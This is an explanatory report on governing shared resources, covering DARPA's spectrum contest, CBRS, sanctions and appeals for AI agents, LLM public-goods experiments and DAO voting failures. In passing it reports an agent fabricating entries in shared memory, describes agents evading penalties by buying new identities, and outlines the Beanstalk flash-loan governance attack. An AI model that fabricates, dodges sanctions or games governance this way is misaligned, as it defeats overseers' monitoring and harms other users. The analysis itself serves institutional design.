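Some matches included an incumbent, an established user whom the teams had to protect. A passive incumbent only listened, and reported how much interference it was receiving and how much it could tolerate. When total interference exceeded what the incumbent could tolerate, Zylinium's gateway silenced its radios, except for brief coordination messages twice a second, until the incumbent reported that the problem was over.

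An active incumbent, such as a radar on a vehicle, transmitted on and off. Zylinium's software worked out the radar's schedule from its interference reports. In one match, the software found a six-second cycle, divided it into slots of a tenth of a second, and transmitted only in the slots when the radar was off. When five copies of Zylinium's network played together in the hardest scenario of this kind, all five reached the required score.

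However, a careful team could not protect an incumbent by itself. Shea (2020), in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, shows a match in which another team's transmissions defeated the protection. Zylinium also gave passive incumbents less than absolute priority. Its software gave an incumbent's reservation the same weight as requests from three teams, so it would enter the incumbent's channels if three teams had asked for all the others.

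### A reward tied to the worst-served team

DARPA gave teams a reason to leave room for one another through the scoring. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the points that team *i* earns in one second, and let *T* be a threshold. The team's match score for that second is

- *s*<sub>i</sub>, if all five teams are above *T*
- the lowest of the five teams' points, if any team is not.

Suppose *T* is 20 and team A can either share the band or take most of it.

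| What happens | A's own points | Weakest team's points | A's match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| A hogs and the weakest team fails | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| A hogs and the weakest team copes | 40 | 21 | 40 |

If A simply kept its own points, it would always hog. Under DARPA's rule, hogging gains A 16 points if the weakest team copes and loses it 16 if that team fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, A expects 8*p* + 40(1 − *p*) points from hogging, which is more than 24 only when *p* is below one half. The score reports are therefore valuable because A needs to know how close the weakest team is to the threshold.

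The rule guarantees a minimum but not equal shares. Once every team is above the threshold, A has no reason to leave anyone more than the minimum. The rule also penalizes all five teams when one fails, even if the cause is that team's own bad radio.

In an earlier contest, held in 2013 and 2014, DARPA scored each team in three-team cooperative matches by adding its delivered packets to those of its better-performing rival. A team could therefore cooperate with one rival and crowd out the other without lowering its own score. Using the lowest score instead closed that loophole.

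The format of the final nevertheless undid much of the new rule's effect. In the knockout rounds, DARPA added up each team's match scores, so five teams that shared a low score in one match fell behind teams that had not played in it. Only five teams reached the final, so all of them played in every match, and DARPA ranked them within each match instead. If a rival had 30 points and team A had 24, A could hog spectrum, bring everyone's score down to 8 and turn a defeat into a draw.

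Zylinium's engineers realised late in the contest how aggressive their rivals had become. They wrote that they had made "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". They added one mode that used more spectrum than the network needed, to disrupt other teams, and another that raised each radio's transmission power. In one practice match, the network expanded from 7 MHz to 17 MHz of a 20 MHz band whenever the weakest team reached 75 per cent of the threshold, before that team was safe, and retreated when the weakest team fell back. In these modes, the network ignored channel requests from any team above the threshold. Shea also lists "channels to jam" among the settings that the winning team's radio adjusted.

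### Who won, and whether teams told the truth

The final took place in Los Angeles in October 2019. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize by one point over MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers (Hill, *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*). DARPA's programme manager said the teams had packed 3.5 times more wireless signals into the spectrum than static or coarse sharing allows. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the reports or the scoring rule and how much from better radios. In a preliminary event that began in December 2018, the organisers had compared shared use with a baseline of fixed 5 MHz assignments, RCR Wireless reported. According to the programme manager, quoted in Space Daily's *DARPA awards 6 teams during final Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Qualifier*, that was the first time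 autonomous sharing did better than the status quo.

Teams reported their frequencies truthfully, at least when DARPA checked. To qualify, a team had to show that its transmissions matched its announcements. DARPA allowed an error of 17 per cent outside the announced blocks, and Zylinium's error was 5 per cent in a typical run. DARPA also checked some reports of spectrum use and scores during the contest. Teams above the threshold did not have to report their true scores, so rivals could still see which teams needed help but not which team was winning.

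One team reported positions so wrong that its radios appeared to be extremely far away, and Zylinium's software capped all distances at 5,000 metres in response. The misreporting was probably a mistake, because rivals take less care to avoid a transmitter that seems distant. Falsely reporting a failing score would have been more tempting, since Zylinium and perhaps others would then have given up spectrum. It is unclear how often teams tried this. When one team stopped reporting its score, Zylinium's software stopped counting it as part of the match and no longer protected it.

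### How much the radios learned

DARPA (2019) credited the victory partly to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. But the GatorWings team says it used learning only to help choose channels, while conventional optimisation and fixed procedures decided which data to send and when. In the last weeks, rivals changed their strategies faster than the learned part could adapt, so the team replaced it with hand-written rules. Shea also says the team had too little training data. Zylinium also relied on written rules and optimisation. The contest is good evidence that independent programs can divide spectrum within seconds, but weak evidence that they can learn to do so.

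Researchers have since given learning a larger part. Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, trained radars to share a 100 MHz band without exchanging any messages. Each radar could see which frequencies were in use, but not by whom. Its main reward for a pulse was

*B*<sub>clean</sub> − α*B*<sub>collided</sub>

where the two *B*s are the bandwidth it used without and with a collision, and α is the weight of the penalty. If α were 5, a radar that used 20 MHz, 4 MHz of it in collision, would get 16 − 20 = −4. Using 15 MHz without a collision would earn it 15.

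A radar transmits for only a twentieth of the time and listens for the rest, so Elliott and colleagues treated its frequencies as reserved between pulses. If a second radar moved in, only the newcomer was penalised. Their method earned the highest average reward of the main methods compared across five simulated and recorded environments, with few collisions. But every radar had the same reward, and the simulator detected each intrusion and deducted the penalty. In a real band, an owner could train its radar on a reward with a smaller α, and somebody else would have to find and penalise the intruder.

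Spectrum researchers have used language models mainly as traders. In *BLAST*, Abognah and Basir (2026) simulated a market in which one agent sold 25 blocks of 10 MHz to three others, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared a posted price, an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding what the spectrum is worth to it, because a lower bid can lose the auction but can't reduce the price it would pay. The table compares the total gain to buyers and sellers with the gain when agents followed fixed formulas.

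| Buyers and agents | Posted price | Winner pays own bid | Winner pays second bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different needs, language models | $2,775 | $2,600 | $3,050 |
| Different needs, fixed formulas | $2,800 | $2,775 | $2,550 |
| Equal needs, language models | $4,050 | $3,525 | $4,050 |
| Equal needs, fixed formulas | $3,975 | $3,975 | $4,275 |

The language models did better in only two of the six comparisons, and they left wealth more unequal in all four auctions. Abognah and Basir had also designed the agents to bid close to their true valuations in the second-bid auction, so the result does not show that the models worked out this strategy. *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* (2026) proposes a more ambitious system, not yet in service, in which agents would sense the spectrum, reason about users' needs and coordinate access themselves, with help from language models.

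### The Citizens Broadband Radio Service

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) shares the US band from 3550 to 3700 MHz among factories, airports, rural internet providers and others. It has three tiers of users:

- Incumbents, chiefly naval radars, have protection from everyone else.
- Holders of priority licences, bought at auction, have protection from the free tier.
- General users pay nothing for a licence and may transmit where the higher tiers leave room, but have no protection from interference.

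A general or priority user must register each radio with a company that runs a spectrum access system, a database that grants permission to transmit. Several of these companies can serve the same area, so they have to exchange records and recalculate what each radio may do. Suppose a protected receiver can tolerate 10 units of interference, and one company's radios produce 7 units there while another's produce 6. Each company, looking only at its own records, would find its radios within the limit, even though the total is 13. Shea gives the timescale of spectrum management in CBRS as one day, compared with seconds in DARPA's contest.

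The Navy does not register its radars' movements in these databases. Instead, sensors along the coast detect the radars and alert the administrators. FCC rules give the administrators five minutes to move the affected radios to another frequency or suspend them. A proposal published by the NTIA, which manages the federal government's use of spectrum, would have incumbents report their use directly, in near real time. According to the proposal, this would be more secure and reliable than sensing and would give incumbents more control over the information.

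A sensor can detect a user that reports nothing, but it can't measure how much interference a distant receiver is getting. DARPA's passive incumbents could report that interference, though rivals had to trust the reports. For ordinary CBRS users, the administrators mostly calculate interference from registered details, so a wrong location or antenna height can lead to a wrong decision.

Competition among the administrators is also shrinking. Google will stop running its database on 10 June 2027, and Federated Wireless already had about 85 per cent of the market in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). Federated warned that a last-minute rush to switch could interrupt service. A user who distrusts an administrator can threaten to leave, but the threat is weaker with few alternatives.

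### What the radios' owners cannot decide

The table sets both systems beside Ostrom's eight principles.

| Principle | DARPA's contest | CBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Qualified teams share a fixed band | Users register every radio |
| Local fit and fair return | Use adapts within seconds; points reward delivery, not restraint | Rights vary by place and tier; priority users pay |
| Users help change the rules | Teams helped develop the language; DARPA set the scoring | Users may comment; the FCC decides |
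| Accountable monitoring | Teams watch one another; DARPA makes some checks | Administrators keep records; sensors detect radar |
| Graduated sanctions | A failing team lowers everyone's score, whoever caused it | Administrators can suspend a radio |
| Quick dispute resolution | No arbiter for rival claims within a match | Administrators coordinate, with the FCC above them |
| Right to organise | Teams may coordinate through the language, within DARPA's rules | Users may coordinate, within the FCC's rules |
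| Nested layers | Radio, gateway, group of gateways | Radio, administrator, FCC |

Both do well on boundaries and monitoring and badly on collective choice. The contest came closer to collective choice because its teams shaped the language as they used it. The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge's project page for the language, *Phase 3 SC2 CIL Project*, even suggested that networks could use its messages to hold votes. But teams could not vote on the scoring, which mattered more than the language, so when the final began to reward aggression, they could only choose how aggressive to be.

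CBRS users face a similar problem with higher stakes. In July 2026, 96.3 per cent of CBRS radios used the free tier, according to an analysis of one administrator's data reported in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC has asked whether to allow higher power in the band, and some of the largest mobile carriers are urging it to do so. A stronger signal helps a carrier serve a wide area with fewer masts, but it also reaches more of the neighbours' receivers. Congress added to the uncertainty in July 2025 with a law that requires the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum and does not exempt CBRS, as Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* explains.

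An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let big carriers wreck America’s most innovative spectrum band* (2026), predicts that higher power would cut throughput at some factories by a factor of 1,000 and reduce a major airport's network capacity by nearly a third. These figures come from an opponent of the change, but stronger signals do interfere more with other radios sharing the band, which reduces their capacity.

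Existing users can argue their case to the FCC but cannot block its decision. One argument for this is that the carriers' customers also have an interest in the band, and a vote among its present users would exclude them. Giving each registered radio a vote would also favour whoever installed the most equipment. An elected council of operators, with a seat for each tier, could avoid that bias and set the technical rules that affect only its members, while the FCC still decided who may enter the band.

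## Graduated sanctions and dispute resolution for AI agents

Whoever sets the rules for a shared resource must also decide what happens when a user breaks one and who settles any dispute. Ostrom's fifth and sixth design principles call for graduated sanctions and for quick, cheap ways to resolve disputes. Ostrom observed both practices among people, who remember their last penalty and want to avoid another. An AI agent may not remember a penalty or try to avoid the next one, although its operator usually will.

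### Fines and promises in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people need an outside enforcer to keep their promises about a shared resource. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, summarises the design and results. Eight players each received 25 tokens a round. They could put them into a common pool or into an alternative that paid a fixed amount per token. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, its gain over the alternative was proportional to

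*X*(72 − *X*).

The group's gain is largest when the players put in 36 tokens in total. But if seven players put in 8 tokens each, the eighth earns most by doing the same. The total is then 64, and the group gets just under 40 per cent of the possible gain. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, and the players had 200 tokens between them.

In some groups, players could also punish each other by paying a fee after each round to fine another player, whom they knew only by a computer number. The fees ranged from 5 to 20 cents and the fines from 10 to 80 cents (Ostrom 1998, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*). The table shows the average gain as a percentage of the maximum.

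| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Fines imposed without discussion left players worse off than no fines at all. Players mostly fined heavy users, but some who had been fined took what Ostrom called "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Groups that voted for fines rarely had to use them, since only 4 per cent of their decisions broke the agreement, compared with 25 per cent in groups that had a single discussion and no fines.

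Discussion showed players the best joint strategy, and it also let them make promises and scold whoever broke them. When the economist Moir simply told players which joint strategy would earn the most, their behaviour changed for only one round.

The table's comparison of imposed and chosen fines is less reliable than it looks. Only six groups could choose, and all their members had played earlier versions of the game. Four adopted fines. The two that declined earned 56 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time, but groups that could agree on fines may already have been more cooperative. A later experiment with a different shared good found that fines did not raise cooperation, whether or not people could talk. The evidence that fines can backfire when nobody has discussed them is therefore stronger than the evidence that voting on them makes them effective.

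### Why penalties start small

People break rules by mistake as well as on purpose, and a harsh first penalty punishes both equally. Suppose an honest agent has a 1 per cent chance of an accidental breach each day. If one breach leads to a ban, the agent has a 97 per cent chance of losing its access within a year. If a ban requires four breaches in a week, that chance falls below one in a thousand, while an agent that breaks the rule every day is still banned on the fourth day.

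Small penalties also matter to users who follow the rules. Many people will restrain themselves only while others do the same, so they want to know that somebody is watching for breaches. A modest fine can reassure them as well as a heavy one, provided they hear about it. In Ostrom's experiments, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a player return to the agreement, even though nobody knew who had broken it. Among agents, a public log of breaches and penalties could give operators the same reassurance.

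The calculation above assumes that accidents are independent, but in software they often are not. An agent with a faulty clock may exceed its quota every hour and be banned as quickly as one that cheats deliberately.

### What a new identity costs

Under the deterrence condition behind the Cournot market's governance graph, a breach does not pay if the chance of detection *p* times the penalty *S* is at least the gain *G*. With a gain of 3 and a detection rate of 0.25, the penalty must be at least 12. But an offender who can abandon its identity and buy another for *c* will never pay more than *c*, so the condition becomes

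*p* × min(*S*, *c*) ≥ *G*.

If an offender can replace its identity for 5, a penalty of 12, or even 1,000, deters no better than a penalty of 5. The detection rate must then rise to 3/5, or 0.6, to deter violations. At the old rate of 0.25, the offender breaks the rule four times on average before the monitor catches it, gains 12, and starts again for 5. This is the Sybil problem with identities used one after another.

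A mild first penalty weakens deterrence further when an agent can buy a new identity. Suppose the first offence brings only a warning and the second a penalty of 12. The offender accepts the warning, then buys a new identity for 5 when the monitor catches it again. This averages 2.5 per detection, which is less than the gain of 3 from each offence, so even perfect detection would not deter it.

One remedy is to count offences by operator, so that a new agent inherits the old one's record. Where operators are hard to identify, a commons can make replacing an identity more expensive. If newcomers earn 2 less per round for their first four rounds, a replacement costs 5 + 8 = 13, and a single penalty of 12 again deters offences at a detection rate of 0.25. A refundable deposit has a similar effect, because the commons already holds the money when the offence occurs. Honest newcomers bear these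 costs too, and an operator with little capital may be unable to afford a deposit that is trivial for a large company.

### Deterring operators and containing agents

The deterrence condition assumes an offender who compares the gain from a breach with the expected penalty. An agent can do this only if it has a record of its past penalties when it next acts and its training or instructions give it a reason to avoid more. A developer can supply the record by adding the agent's standing to its prompt, as happened every round in the Cournot experiment. The reason usually has to come from the operator, who loses money or customers when the agent loses access, so a fine needs to be charged to the operator's account.

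Containment limits the harm an agent can do, even if the agent doesn't know it has been penalised. Slowing an agent from 5,000 requests an hour to 100 removes 98 per cent of its load. Containment depends most on how soon the restriction begins. An agent can send 5,000 requests before it is slowed if the monitor checks once an hour, but only about 83 if it checks every minute. A larger fine would change neither figure unless the operator intervened.

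In *Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson (2026) designed graduated sanctions for both purposes, as part of a protocol for a knowledge base that agents write and review together. The sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans, and coordinated manipulation counts more heavily than bad content. Agents and operators can look up their standing at any time, so an agent that doesn't remember a warning can still check. At the higher levels, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent. Newcomers start with the smallest voting weight and cannot review others' work.

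If an agent's errors look random, such as duplicate submissions or badly formatted entries, the protocol quarantines it instead of moving it up the sanctions ladder. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Errors that consistently favour bad content suggest an attack and lead to sanctions. The quarantine has a time limit, after which an unrepaired agent joins the ordinary ladder. An operator can start a quarantine by reporting its own agent as broken, so the limit prevents a cheat from using quarantine to avoid sanctions indefinitely. An attacker could still add random errors to look faulty.

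The sanctions ladder remains untested. Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types, including honest, lazy, broken and malicious ones, for 500 rounds, and ran the simulation 30 times in each of two settings. No agent committed enough violations within 50 rounds to receive even the lowest sanction. The thresholds may have been too lenient, or the reputation system may have reduced bad agents' influence before they reached the thresholds. Johnson reports that honest and broken agents received serious sanctions at a rate of 3.3 per cent in one setting and 6.8 per cent in the other, but these figures were identical with the ladder switched off, so they can't measure its mistakes. He did not test the quarantine separately either.

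### Whether language models punish

In Ostrom's experiments, players paid to punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

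If all seven are in one group, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. An agent therefore gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20, although everyone is better off if everyone contributes. In the sanctioning group, members could spend tokens from a second allowance to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. Six punishments, one from each of the others, would take 18 tokens from a free-rider, more than it gained by not contributing, but each agent would rather leave the punishing to others because it uses up the punisher's own tokens.

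The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which the design was based on. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how much o3-mini reasons before it answers.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
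| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama agents contributed as much as people did, with hardly any punishment. Joining the sanctioning group did not guarantee cooperation, because o3-mini agents at the medium setting always joined it but contributed only slightly more than half their tokens.

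Punishment also reduced the agents' earnings. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At the high setting, o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round from their contributions if nobody had punished anyone. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Fines imposed without discussion similarly reduced earnings in Ostrom's laboratory experiments.

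Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than others. That reasonably describes the models they tested in early 2025, but all their reasoning models came from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, and two of the set-ups ran only once. Current models may behave differently. The experiment also could not test graduated sanctions, because the agents' labels changed every round and no agent could recognise a repeat offender and raise the penalty. It also did not show what happens when enforcement stops. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, found the same gap in two related studies of language-model agents.

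Two of these researchers have since argued, with other colleagues, that agent societies do not simply need more punishment. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes a sanction from what makes it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. When a server slows an agent, for example, the operator should be able to find out which rule the agent broke, and the server's users should accept the enforcer's authority. The slowdown should match the harm, and somebody should be able to lift it. The paper proposes experiments that vary the method of enforcement and the routes to repair. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues say on their workshop poster that they do not yet have all the answers.

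### Settling a dispute over shared memory

A penalty can be reversed only if somebody can challenge it, and the outcome will often depend on what the agent had reason to believe. Agents increasingly get their beliefs from shared memory, meaning notes that one agent writes and others load in later sessions. A false note can mislead every agent that loads it, and checking notes takes reviewers' time.

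Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that a note should enter shared memory only if it has supporting evidence and a named person or process approves it. Each agent also keeps a private memory, so that specialised agents don't all become alike. The shared record shows who drafted a note, what supported it, who approved it and which version it replaced. Cuadros and colleagues compare this arrangement with Ostrom's principles because it has boundaries, monitoring and a way to resolve conflicts.

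Suppose the operators of a server cut the hourly quota from 1,000 requests to 600, but an approved note in shared memory still gives the old figure. An agent loads the note and sends 900 requests, and the server slows it. The agent's operator objects. A commons could combine the two designs, Johnson's for disputes and Cuadros and colleagues' for memory, to settle the case in four steps:

1. Notice: the server tells the agent and its operator which rule the agent broke, when and by how much, what the penalty is and how to appeal. It also posts this information where the agent can find it in its next session.
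2. Evidence: the server's log shows the 900 requests. The note's history shows who wrote and approved it, and when. A record of what the agent loaded shows whether it had really relied on the note.
3. Appeal: reviewers who took no part in the first decision examine the evidence. When an agent challenges an accepted entry, Johnson's protocol requires more reviewers than the original decision did. If their vote is unclear, an arbiter examines whether the process was fair, and a dispute over the arbiter's ruling goes to a person.
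4. Repair: the server lifts the slowdown and removes the breach from the agent's record, so that it does not raise the next penalty. A corrected note replaces the old one, which stays in the history marked as superseded. The server sends the correction to every agent that loaded the error.

Erasing the old note would be simpler, but it would also destroy the evidence that the next agent needs for its own appeal.

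The slowdown can stay in force during the appeal, because an agent that turns out to be innocent loses only some time. Suspension is riskier if the agent runs something that cannot wait. Johnson's protocol makes a similar distinction for content. A reviewer can immediately hide an illegal or dangerous entry pending a full review, but ordinary disputed entries stay visible.

Reviewers also need to judge independently. In Johnson's milder setting, 82.6 per cent of accepted entries were good when reviewers could not see one another's votes, compared with 74.4 per cent when they could. The size of this effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, since a tenth of the agents were programmed to copy the most reputable voter. Hiding votes would not help if all the reviewers ran on the same model and made the same mistake.

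Appeals that are easy to file invite abuse, because an agent can file thousands of them. Johnson limits how many disputes each agent may file and lowers its reputation when one is frivolous. A refundable deposit could also deter frivolous appeals. Suppose a penalty costs an agent 4, and an appeal requires a deposit of 2 that the agent loses if the appeal fails. An appeal with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4, while one with a 10 per cent chance is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, so the agent's operator has no reason to file it.

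An operator may also admit the breach but argue that it was justified. Yehia and colleagues built simulated road users that apply three tests before breaking a traffic rule: whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would work as well. An arbiter could apply the same tests afterwards, but would need the logs to check the agent's account.

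The evidence for these dispute procedures is thin. No agent in Johnson's simulation reached the limit on disputes, and he did not simulate arbitration. Cuadros and colleagues describe one running system, without a comparison group. Before the system had a review process, three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. After the process began, an agent still fabricated something, and the operator responded by approving a rule about when agents should abstain.

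By late April 2026 the system's shared memory held 12 event records and eight principles, each of which the operator had personally approved. One person can manage that number, but Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that a human approver can become a bottleneck and may be biased. A server that penalises thousands of agents an hour would have to settle most appeals automatically and send only the hardest or most serious ones to people.

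## How decentralized autonomous organizations make collective choices

Members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) vote on its rules, and programs carry out the result. The radio teams and website visitors, by contrast, could not vote on the rules that mattered most to them. A DAO keeps its treasury and voting procedure in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that none can alter it alone. An AI agent can join as easily as a person, because most of these contracts check only whether a voter holds tokens. Votes are public, so researchers can measure whose votes decide the outcome.

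### From proposal to payment

OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* explains how to build a typical DAO from ready-made contracts. A decision goes through six steps:

1. Each token carries one vote. Before the vote counts, the holder must assign it to a delegate, who can be the holder.
2. Somebody proposes an exact action, such as a transfer of 50,000 tokens from the treasury to a team's wallet, and adds a description in ordinary language.
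3. After a delay, one day in the guide, the contract takes a snapshot of how many votes each delegate has. Tokens bought later don't count, and nobody can vote, move the tokens to another account and vote again.
4. Delegates have a week to vote for, against or abstain. The proposal passes if more votes are for than against, and if the votes for and the abstentions together reach a quorum, usually 4 per cent of all tokens.
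5. A contract called a timelock holds the approved action for a set period, so that users who object can take their money out first.
6. When the period ends, anyone can trigger the payment, and no official can refuse it.

Suppose a DAO has a $30 million treasury, 10 million tokens worth $100 million in total, and a quorum of 400,000 tokens. If nobody else votes, someone who buys a quorum at that price, for $4 million, can spend the whole treasury. High turnout is therefore a DAO's main protection against such a buyer.

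### The match with Ostrom's principles

Rozas Domingo, Tenorio Fornés and colleagues (2021), in *When Ostrom Meets Blockchain*, asked whether communities could use blockchains to govern a commons. They disagreed with enthusiasts who expect code and markets to replace social organisation, and with critics who consider central institutions indispensable. They identified six things that blockchains make easier: issuing tokens, writing rules that enforce themselves, automating routine tasks, sharing control of the infrastructure, making records public, and letting groups rely on code where they don't trust one another. The table matches such features to the eight design principles and gives the main weakness of each match.

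| Principle | Blockchain feature | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Tokens mark who may vote | Anyone with money can join within minutes |
| Local fit and fair return | Contracts can pay contributors by formula | Buying tokens earns the same votes as doing the work |
| Users help change the rules | Token votes change the code | Users without tokens have no vote |
| Accountable monitoring | Anyone can inspect the ledger | Addresses don't reveal who is behind them |
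| Graduated sanctions | Contracts can take part of a deposit for each breach | Programmers must foresee the breach |
| Quick dispute resolution | Contracts can send a dispute to a vote | Code cannot judge what a rule was meant to do |
| Right to organise | No platform owner can overwrite the rules | Founders sometimes keep a veto |
| Nested layers | One DAO can hold votes in another | An intermediary can capture the larger body |

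The third principle is the hardest to meet in most digital institutions. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) criticise designers who borrow Ostrom's ideas but leave every decision to an administrator. Suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can make users feel consulted without giving them any power. A DAO vote improves on a poll because it is binding. But Frey and colleagues point out that the skills needed to build digital systems concentrate power in a small technical group, and a DAO's proposals are code that most members can't check.

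### Who decides in practice

*The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 DAOs as they stood on 31 January 2023. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the votes. Six delegates held a majority in the lending service Compound, and eleven did in the exchange Uniswap.

Results were similar in a larger and more recent sample. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

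Few DAO members vote. Cong and colleagues found an average participation rate of 6.3 per cent, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), while *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research showing that participation had fallen to between 1 and 2 per cent of eligible voters. For comparison, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) reports that about 70 per cent of shareholders in US companies take part. These studies don't all count participation in the same way, but *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that DAOs have lower participation and more concentrated voting power than traditional firms.

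Apathy only partly explains low turnout. In the 36 DAOs where holders must register before voting, Pahari and colleagues found that on average only 21 per cent of members' tokens were registered. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold many tokens for their customers in the exchanges' own accounts. When the exchange Binance registered such tokens to vote in Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw, but the customers still couldn't vote. In ENS, which runs a naming service, almost 30 per cent of the votes cast each day came from accounts with no voting power, probably because their owners didn't know that they had to name themselves as delegates.

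Delegation gives a voice to people who don't follow every proposal, but they seldom check on their delegate. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of those who had chosen a representative on the Cardano blockchain had never switched, even when the representative stopped voting. In March 2026 the ten largest representatives held 48.7 per cent of the active votes, though these votes came to less than 8 per cent of all Cardano's coins. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) criticises a popular voting website for ranking delegates mainly by size, which probably helps the largest grow.

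Concentration figures depend heavily on what the researcher counts. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), excluding tokens in the treasury's timelock and at an address that nobody can use lowers one measure of Uniswap's concentration from 73.8 to 35.1 per cent. Excluding those held by exchanges and a token distributor brings it down to 29.1 per cent. Figures can also understate concentration, because one person can hold several addresses. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper on four DAOs, Born, Gati and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters.

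Some DAOs have higher participation. ENS made people choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and on average about 60 per cent of its holders voted, either directly or through a delegate. DAOs can also act quickly. When the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 threatened the reserves behind MakerDAO's dollar-linked currency, MakerDAO's members proposed, approved and carried out emergency limits within 48 hours.

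### Three failures

The best-known DAO failure came from a flaw in code, not from a vote. In 2016 a DAO named The DAO sold tokens to pay for projects that its members would choose. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw in its contract to a cash machine that pays out before it reduces the customer's balance. Someone with 100 coins could withdraw them five times before the balance changed and receive 500. On 17 June an attacker took about a third of the money raised, roughly $60 million.

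The contract had no means of getting the money back, so people outside it had to act. Developers wrote a new version of Ethereum, the blockchain The DAO ran on, to move the stolen coins to a recovery address. In an informal vote, 87 per cent of the coins voted were in favour, but only 5.5 per cent of holders took part, according to slides by Osterrieder (2025). The change took effect on 20 July, and opponents kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The DAO's members got their money back because they could appeal to a larger community, which had its own reasons to act because the theft threatened confidence in a young currency.

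Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-linked currency, lost its funds in April 2022 through a vote that followed the rules in its code. Beanstalk allowed emergency proposals to take effect after 24 hours if they had two-thirds of the votes. The attacker submitted proposals that sent the organisation's assets to an address of their own and waited a day. They then took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes what that transaction did:

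1. It borrowed more than $1 billion.
2. It exchanged the money for assets that carried votes in Beanstalk and deposited them, which gave the attacker about 79 per cent of the vote.
3. It approved the proposal and emptied the treasury.
4. It repaid the loan.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept about $80 million, or $76 million according to Halborn's *Explained*, and the rest went on repayments, fees and trading losses. Beanstalk based voting power on the deposits it held at the time of the vote. An earlier snapshot would have given the borrowed assets no votes. The 24-hour wait came before the decisive vote, so members had no time to respond to the result. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that an auditing firm blamed this flaw and said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked, but that the developers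 disputed the firm's account.

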